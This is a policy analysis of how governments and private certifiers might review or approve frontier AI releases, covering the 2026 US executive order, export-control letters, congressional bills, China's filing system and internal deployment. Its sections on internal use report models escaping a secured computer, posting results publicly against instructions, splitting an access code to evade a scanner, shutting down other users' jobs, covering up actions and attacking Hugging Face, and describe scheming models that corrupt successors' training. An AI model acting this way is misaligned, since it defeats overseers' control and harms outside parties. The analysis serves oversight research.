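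The influence of that threat on OpenAI is harder to establish. The company had begun discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the letter to Anthropic, and described its cooperation as voluntary. It also called the preview the best route to a wider release within weeks. A company could sincerely believe that and still fear an export-control letter, since receiving one could delay the release.

### Who chose the customers?

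On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that US government officials were dictating who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had previously chosen those customers themselves, through programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak.

A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," according to Quartz (2026). This accurately describes the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 preview or with the June letter in which Lutnick exempted particular organisations from the ban on Mythos 5. The broader claim that officials controlled both companies' lists in July is less certain because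 it relies on anonymous sources.

A place on one of these lists gives a bank, for instance, a head start over its competitors in fixing its software. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give early access to its own party and refuse the other, though it does not allege that this has happened.

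### An unpublished framework

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for completing the framework. Three days later they briefed companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review of up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, so no single office would be responsible for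 the result.

The government reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This makes the tests more relevant, because officials examine something close to what customers will use. But a serious problem found in the fourth week could be difficult to fix without delaying the launch.

*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open-weight models, although officials told companies they might extend it to these models. This is a large gap if the aim is to prevent harm, because nobody can recall published weights.

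Secrecy also creates problems for companies that were not at the meetings. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried these companies might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

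Little public information is available about later releases. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launching it in July. OpenAI told the administration about Astra in advance, but said it delayed that model, and later dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own findings. Outsiders can't tell whether officials reviewed either model for the full 30 days or asked for changes, so it is unclear whether the direct intervention of June and July continued into the autumn.

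### Was this prior approval or notice?

The government influenced releases in three ways, which differ in what happens if officials do nothing and in whether a company can challenge them.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's authority over federal agencies. Companies take part voluntarily | The 2018 export-control act and its regulations | None announced |
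| Default if officials are silent | The launch goes ahead | No foreign national may use the models | OpenAI could legally launch, but it waited |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no stated consequence when they end | None | None published |
| Grounds for refusal | None, because the order gives no power to refuse | Risks to national security, with no details made public | Hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos, with no published standard |
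| Appeal | None under the order | No route announced, though a customer sued | No formal decision to appeal against |

As written, the executive order is weaker than a notice-only rule, since a developer doesn't have to notify anyone. The June letter worked first as a recall and then as a prior approval requirement, since the models stayed unavailable to foreigners until the government agreed to restore access.

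GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. Officials had no announced legal power to block the launch, but OpenAI waited for their agreement, so they had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but not formal authority. Companies going public accept a similar delay from the SEC, but they can read its rules to learn what it may object to.

The Center for American Progress calls the whole arrangement "de facto licensing". The term fairly describes late June and early July, when the two companies in practice needed the government's agreement to offer their best models widely. It is less well supported for the months since, because little is known about how officials handled later models.

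De Mooy proposes that a review should have a fixed maximum length and that the launch should go ahead by default when it ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Developers could then plan their releases. The executive order implies this default without stating it, and the GPT-5.6 preview showed that the default matters little if a company is afraid to rely on it.

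The grounds for holding back a model are the least clear part of the arrangement. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But they could publish which kinds of capabilities lead to a review. The government has long done this with export rules for computer hardware, publishing performance limits while keeping its assessment methods classified.

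A company that disagrees has few options. Anthropic disputed the June letter but complied with it and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the letter down, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. The department then withdrew the letter, which probably left the court with little to decide. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer before any judge has settled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

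## Should a government or an independent certifier hold a legal veto?

Congress could let an official stop the release of a frontier model, or make release depend on a certificate from a private body. Both ideas have serious supporters, including companies that would have to comply. Neither is law in the United States, but China has required something close to government approval since 2023.

### The case for a government veto

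Anthropic is among the best-known supporters of a veto. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should be rigorously tested, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10 June 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department's letter took two of Anthropic's own models offline, but the company still wanted Congress to create a blocking power with a transparent process. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for more authority than current law or existing bills would give, with fines that rise with a company's global revenue.

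The main argument for a veto is that outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model, bear much of the harm but have no say in whether it is deployed. Opponents can reply that the patients could sue, but a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a government can hold every American developer to the same test. An OpenAI executive made a similar point to Politico: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), which quotes the remark, suggests that large developers also like rules that keep competitors out.

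The government also has secret information relevant to the decision. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to break into power stations and which military systems have unfixed flaws, and a developer can't weigh dangers it doesn't know about. But this advantage is easy to overstate. According to Anthropic, officials acted in June because of a finding by Amazon's researchers, which didn't require secret intelligence.

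Several senators accept the need for some power of this kind but object to how the administration used its own. Their August letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), states that the government "cannot be passive" as dangerous capabilities emerge, but criticises the secrecy and process behind the June letter to Anthropic.

### The case against

Officials could use a veto as a political weapon. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand that a model give answers they like as a condition of release. The think tank still wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. This is reasonable because officials held back two companies' models in June without a statute written for the purpose,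 and rejecting one now would not stop them from trying again.

Large companies could also capture the process. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, fears a "bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate" (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). He compares AI reviews to American encryption policy in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decrypt phone calls. He thinks such rules protect established firms and slow innovation long before anyone admits it.

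Supporters can answer part of this objection by exempting small companies. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But an exemption doesn't stop the largest firms from shaping the tests. Just Security notes that the June executive order named only AI developers as the government's outside partners in designing its framework.

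Stout also thinks that models improve gradually at finding software flaws, so a single release adds little risk and hardly justifies its own review. He wrote this in June, and his argument has weakened since then because Astra far outperformed its predecessor at exploiting browser flaws. His argument about delay is stronger, because a review could hold up tools that defenders need.

Officials may lack the expertise to use a veto well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. More staff would help, but officials would still need an agreed standard for how much risk is too much.

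An American veto can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights. To address this, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports, Anthropic wants to require safety tests for both open and closed models and tighten limits on selling advanced chips to China. The tests would apply to American companies and the chip limits might slow foreign ones, but neither would permanently prevent people from getting a dangerous capability.

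### Limits on the power

Proposals for a veto share several safeguards, and the events of June show the purpose of each. With published criteria, Anthropic and OpenAI would have known what requirements their models had to meet. A deadline would have let OpenAI plan its launch. If officials had given written reasons, outsiders could have checked them and a court could have tested them against the evidence. An expiry date would have forced officials to justify the restriction again or let it end.

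Anthropic's framework offers the most detailed menu. A government agency could act against a developer only in four situations:

1. The developer has not published the required risk reports, or has not had an independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards in place.

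The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court for these remedies. In an emergency it could impose a restriction first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless the court upheld it.

Under another option, the agency could act against a model only after an independent evaluator had found a fault in it. This would make it hard for a president to punish a critic. But the agency could do nothing about a danger that intelligence agencies knew of and the evaluator had missed, and acting on such knowledge is one of the main reasons for involving the government. A better compromise might let officials act on secret evidence for a few weeks, as long as a judge with a security clearance reviewed that evidence.

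The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override a restriction. An override could help with a ban lasting many months, but Congress is unlikely to act within a few weeks, when a delay hurts the developer most.

### The bills before Congress

None of the three main federal bills would require a government official to approve each frontier model. Two would create powers to stop a model in an emergency, and the third would require testing.

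| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) |
| Who acts | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Energy Department |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already happened | Training above 10^26 operations |
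| Effect on a first release | Goes ahead unless the Secretary intervenes | Goes ahead | Waits until the developer complies with a testing programme |
| Expiry of an order | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None set | The bill relies on testing, not orders |
| Position in Congress | In House committees since July 2026 | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |

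The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most developed emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, so the power would cover unreleased models. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the request arrives on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses by 15 April, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order that includes written findings. A final order issued that day would run until 14 July, and each renewal would need a new finding.

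No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so under this timetable Anthropic could have had the model back before any judge considered whether the evidence justified the shutdown. The Secretary would also be reviewing their own order, though a separate officer could conduct the hearing.

The trigger is broader than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so a Secretary could plausibly find one in many capable models. The main protections against abuse are therefore the bill's deadlines and written findings.

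Another clause would make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at improvised controls like those of June. An administration could try to get around it by citing another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closer to recall power. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, including a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour its developer didn't intend. A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the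 request would be treated as denied, and the model would stay off while the developer went to court.

Lieu and Moran promoted the bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). But the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, so had the bill been law, the company could have argued that it didn't apply, even though the victims were outside the test.

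Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the strictest pre-launch requirements of the three. Before deploying a model above the threshold, a developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested. But the bill does not clearly let the department block a model that performs badly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it. This protects developers from a regulator that keeps expanding the range of systems it covers, but it could leave the law out of date.

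The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, covers much more than the FRONTIER Act, including worker training and international standards. It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bills, describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of that draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

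None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that members had not reached a consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The states offer supporters of a veto little encouragement either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had passed.

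### Would approval violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If a model counts as speech, requiring approval before its release might be a prior restraint.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect an approval law to survive a court challenge. They distinguish "classic" prior restraints, such as an order not to publish certain research, from "administrative" ones, such as a licensing system. To defend a classic restraint, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative restraint has a better chance if its procedures protect applicants, and they class approval of model releases as administrative. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research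 Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, so he has a reason to hope that courts will agree.

Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but it did not extend that reasoning to object code, the version that machines run. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code, since people don't learn ideas by reading trillions of numbers. The ruling also isn't binding precedent.

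The First Amendment objection to a veto is harder to dismiss when it concerns the text a model produces. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects that text as the speech of the person using the model. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive information. Blocking a model would prevent its users from producing a lot of harmless text. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

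Film censorship gives a better idea of what a lawful system might need. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred cinemas from showing films without a state board's approval. The court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's proposal for an agency that has to sue follows this pattern closely. The FRONTIER Act follows it less closely, because the developer has to bring the case and may have to wait 45 days.

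Courts are usually more lenient toward a permit requirement that does not depend on what someone wants to say. A law that requires testing whether a model can hack into a power station is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that requires testing its political answers. The limits that guard against political favouritism would also make a veto easier to defend in court.

Congress would have to pass a law authorizing the veto. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher think the slow pace of federal rulemaking may be a bigger obstacle than the First Amendment, since models could change faster than an agency can revise its rules.

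### How China approves AI services

China has a working system of prior approval, although it mostly guards against a different danger. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching the service.

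The company first tests its own service. The regulator's provincial office then examines the documents and tries out the model before the national office decides. A company that builds an app on an already approved model follows a simpler registration process.

A technical standard from 2024 gives companies more specific targets than anything American officials have published. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

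The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. A regulator can evidently handle many applications when it knows what to check for.

Some companies have waited much longer than others. Baidu, a search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, though part of that wait came before the rules took effect. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had delayed AI features Apple was developing with Alibaba for iPhones in China, because of the trade dispute with the United States. If so, the regulator was using its power over a product to put pressure on a foreign government, which is what opponents of an American veto fear.

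China's experience is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Many of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and a tester can check an answer by reading it, but finding out whether a model could run a cyberattack takes much more work. The rules also exempt models that a company uses internally but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

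### Private certifiers

A third option is to give the technical judgement to private bodies that the government licenses. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve that outcome.
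3. Each AI developer must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the money, skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A private regulator could pay engineers more and change its tests within weeks. Even if it could veto a release, elected officials would still decide how much risk to accept.

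The system depends on the government noticing a lax regulator, which is hard when disasters are rare. Suppose one in 500 of the models a careful regulator approves is catastrophic, compared with one in 100 for a lax regulator, and each approves ten models a year. After five years, the careful regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has about a 61% chance. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods instead of waiting for results, and it would need some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to others.

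Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary certification scheme that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could seek certification from a private body that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

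Ball's plan is voluntary, so it largely avoids the problem of prior restraint. But the certifier can only withhold legal protection and cannot block a launch. A developer in a close race could launch without that protection, and that developer may be the one that most needs a check. Victims of misuse would also lose a chance of compensation, so the certificate would have to prevent enough harm to make up for that.

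The FRONTIER Act would put part of Hadfield and Clark's idea into law. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed *independent verification organisation*. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for its models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The verifier couldn't block a launch, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an emergency order.

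This is a sensible division of work, since the verifier knows the model and the Secretary answers to the public. The government could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of one that approved inadequate safeguards. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. The bill would also let victims of a catastrophe sue a verifier only over deaths or serious injuries, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. PIP's patients would probably have won nothing from TÜV Rheinland under that rule.

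### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, gives unusually direct evidence on this point from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required polluting factories there to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The experiment tested a different arrangement.

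Researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system.

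Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the same audit firm reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one.

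The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator had the same legal powers over both groups, so better information was enough to change what factories did.

The result is strong evidence against letting companies pick their own inspectors, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Smoke measurements are much easier to repeat than evaluations of a frontier model. Two competent evaluators could study the same model and honestly disagree about its risk, so accuracy bonuses would be hard to design for AI evaluators. Central payment and random assignment would be easier to copy. Anthropic's framework suggests both, along with public ratings of evaluators' work, to stop developers from seeking out lenient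 evaluators.

Random assignment could match a model with an evaluator that lacks the right skills, since few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and each may be good at something different. A regulator could group evaluators by skill and draw at random within each group. It would also need enough evaluators that a developer could not win favour with all of them, as it could if there were only two.

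Illinois will provide the first American test of compulsory audits when its annual requirement takes effect in January 2028. An unfavorable audit can't block a launch, but it could influence later releases, because a developer that ignored a published warning would find it harder to claim that it had acted reasonably.

Congress could end the Illinois experiment before it starts. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one of the act's targets. The act would instead require a federal audit every year. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer could still choose and pay the auditor. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal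 rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework.

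## Which versions and stages of release should need a new decision?

A veto over public launches is worth little if the dangerous step comes before or after the launch. A developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before customers do. After the launch, the developer may give the model new tools, loosen its safeguards or publish its weights.

### Use inside the company

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) reports that this unnamed model played a key role, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later and has since deactivated the model. A veto over public release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the model.

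*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes two dangers of internal use. The first is a *scheming* model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If researchers used such a model to build its successors, it could corrupt their training data or insert hidden flaws while appearing safe. The second is that a company, or a few people in it, could gain great economic or political power from a model that outsiders don't know about. This danger is more speculative because it depends on the model being far ahead of everyone else's.

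They propose the following procedure:

1. A team of technical and governance staff tests the model before other employees can use it, especially for scheming and for the ability to evade control.
2. The team restricts access as the results require and reports to an overseeing board.
3. The board decides whether staff may use the model, asking outside experts for help if it is unsure.
4. If the board agrees, it writes a policy on who may use the model and for what.
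5. The board then reviews how staff use the model and can ask for further tests.

The board could consist of independent experts whom the company appoints or, for models that affect national security, government officials. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, though they admit that a company may be able to disband or overrule them. They also point out that governments already regulate some products before launch. In the United States, for example, a pesticide maker needs a permit to test an unregistered product.

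The main difficulty is that the board would decide when it knows least about the model. In its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no coherent hidden goals and went ahead with internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared later. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer. It did so and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another early version, told to stop one test job, shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks. A board with the same evidence would probably have approved internal use too.

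Permission for internal use should therefore be provisional. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company reconsidered such permission. During limited internal use, a model designed to work for long periods got around its restrictions to post a result on a public website, despite instructions to post only to an internal channel. In another task, it split an access code in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

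OpenAI paused internal use, turned these failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It restored limited access only after this test. Restoring access was a second decision, but OpenAI did not say who made it, and the company assessed its own fixes.

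Some later proposals focus on disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report details such as how long internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. This scope is sensible because much of the danger comes from what the company lets the model do.

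Disclosure can inform a later decision, but it often comes too late for the first one. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Staff may have used the model for weeks by then. California's SB 53 requires developers to summarise the risks from internal use, but not to get permission for it. It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

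### When is a limited preview a real test?

A limited preview can give defenders a head start and show whether a model is safe enough for general release. The head start is useful even if the developer has already decided to release the model to everyone.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the head start as a game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both the new model at once, whereas a preview lets the defender use it to fix software while the attacker still has the previous generation. The researchers ran 150 simulations for each new model in a series, and a preview was the best choice in 80–95% of them. The figure was highest for the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The benefit depended on how much better the new model was than the old one, not on how capable it was overall.

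The result assumes that attackers can't join the preview. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.

A preview is a useful test only if a bad result could still stop general release. The Mythos Preview programme met this condition, since Anthropic had not promised to sell the model widely and later released a different one with new guardrails. Astra's preview looks more like a formality. OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced hacking abilities first and that other defenders would follow, but did not specify any result that would stop the expansion. Ordinary users were due to get the model, with stricter safeguards, within days of its first release, which is too little time to find a rare fault, let alone fix it.

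The decider should therefore set the pass marks before the preview starts, when no customer is waiting for a launch date. If nobody makes a second decision, the preview should stay limited or end. During the preview, the company would have to measure at least:

- how many serious incidents occur per million tasks, including long tasks like those future customers will set
- how often hired attackers get past the safeguards, and how long it takes them
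- how many harmful actions the monitoring misses
- how many legitimate requests the safeguards block
- what share of the software flaws found with the model the software's makers have fixed
- whether anyone outside the approved group gained access.

Even a good preview result would leave some doubt, because a preview can miss rare faults. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos versions covering up what they had done in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. If a fault occurs once in a million sessions, a preview with 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The company would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance. A preview is good for finding common faults, but the company has to keep monitoring after general release. Carefully chosen customers also have little reason to misuse the model, so the company needs to hire people to attack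 it.

A developer that has announced a launch may be reluctant to act on bad results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, decide who gets each level of access. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but secret lists of approved customers, like those of summer 2026, could return unless the regulator published its criteria.

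### Which updates need approval?

A version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, another Anthropic model. It was also more likely than Opus 5 to accept users' claims of authorisation that it could not check. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that even a point release can fail a safety review.

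Current rules leave much of this judgment to the developer. Kwon and Casper point out that under the EU's rules, a developer must reassess a model whose capabilities have changed materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. They add that California and New York don't define which changes require a new disclosure between regular reports.

Developers can also change their own triggers. Anthropic once promised a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that also accounts for better methods. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, found that Anthropic announced its new schedule of regular reports without mentioning that it had dropped this trigger.

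A better rule would depend on the type of change and on test results:

| Change | Main concern | What it should need |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Nobody knows its abilities until testers have examined it | Approval |
| Weaker safeguards | More people can reach dangerous abilities the model already has | Approval if the safeguard protects against severe harm, otherwise a record |
| New tools | A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry it out | Approval for tools that run code or act on outside systems, notice for others |
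| More computing at run time | The same model may solve harder problems | Notice within the range already tested, approval beyond it |
| Fine-tuning | Further training may weaken safeguards by accident | A record if the model passes agreed tests, approval if it fails |

New tools deserve attention because they can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update in the form in which people will use it, with its tools and stored memory. More computing at run time can have a similar effect by letting a model work longer on each answer. Charnock and colleagues note that this can raise a model's abilities far beyond what its training would suggest, so a legal threshold based on training alone would miss the change.

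Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve a model's accounting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites research by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody intends this. Developers often let customers fine-tune models. Nobody could approve each customer's version in advance, so approval needs to cover whether to offer the service and with what automatic checks.

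Developers should be able to strengthen safeguards immediately and give notice afterwards, as drug companies can with stronger warnings.

### A change plan for a model

A developer could agree on some updates in advance, as makers of AI-enabled medical devices can. A general-purpose model has no single measure of success, but a plan could set several limits. One useful measure comes from *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, which calculates how often two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

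D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a person. If 200 of 10,000 requests have a different outcome in the new version, D is 2%. A change can be an improvement, so a high D is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the new version is dangerous.

Suppose a hypothetical company's safety officer approves version 1.0 of a model, along with a plan for later versions. The company may fine-tune the model and up to double its computing at run time, but it may not add tools. It tests every new version on 10,000 requests, 2,000 of which the model should refuse, and on 100 hacking tasks. Version 1.0 solved 28 of those tasks. The plan requires a new review if a version:

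- treats more than 3% of the requests differently from version 1.0
- answers more than 20 forbidden requests that version 1.0 refused
- solves more than 33 of the hacking tasks.

| New version | Different from 1.0 | Forbidden requests newly answered | Hacking tasks solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, fine-tuned for accounting | 1.8% | 6 | 29 | The company records the results and releases it |
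| 1.2, fine-tuned again | 3.2% | 9 | 30 | New review |
| 1.1 with twice the run-time computing | 2.1% | 7 | 39 | New review |

Version 1.2 might differ from 1.1 on only 1.7% of requests, so it would pass if the plan compared it with the previous version. Comparing it with the last version the officer fully reviewed prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed, as they can in a chain of medical device predicates. In the last row, the model refuses and answers almost the same requests as before, but its answers to hacking tasks are much better. D doesn't measure this improvement, so the plan needs a separate limit on dangerous abilities.

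The company should first test version 1.0 against itself, because a model's responses vary by chance and some will differ even when the version is the same. The company could train the model to pass a fixed test, so the officer should keep some requests secret and regularly add new ones. Even then, the plan can only catch dangers that someone thought to test for, so an incident in use should suspend the plan, whatever the scores.

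### Releasing the weights

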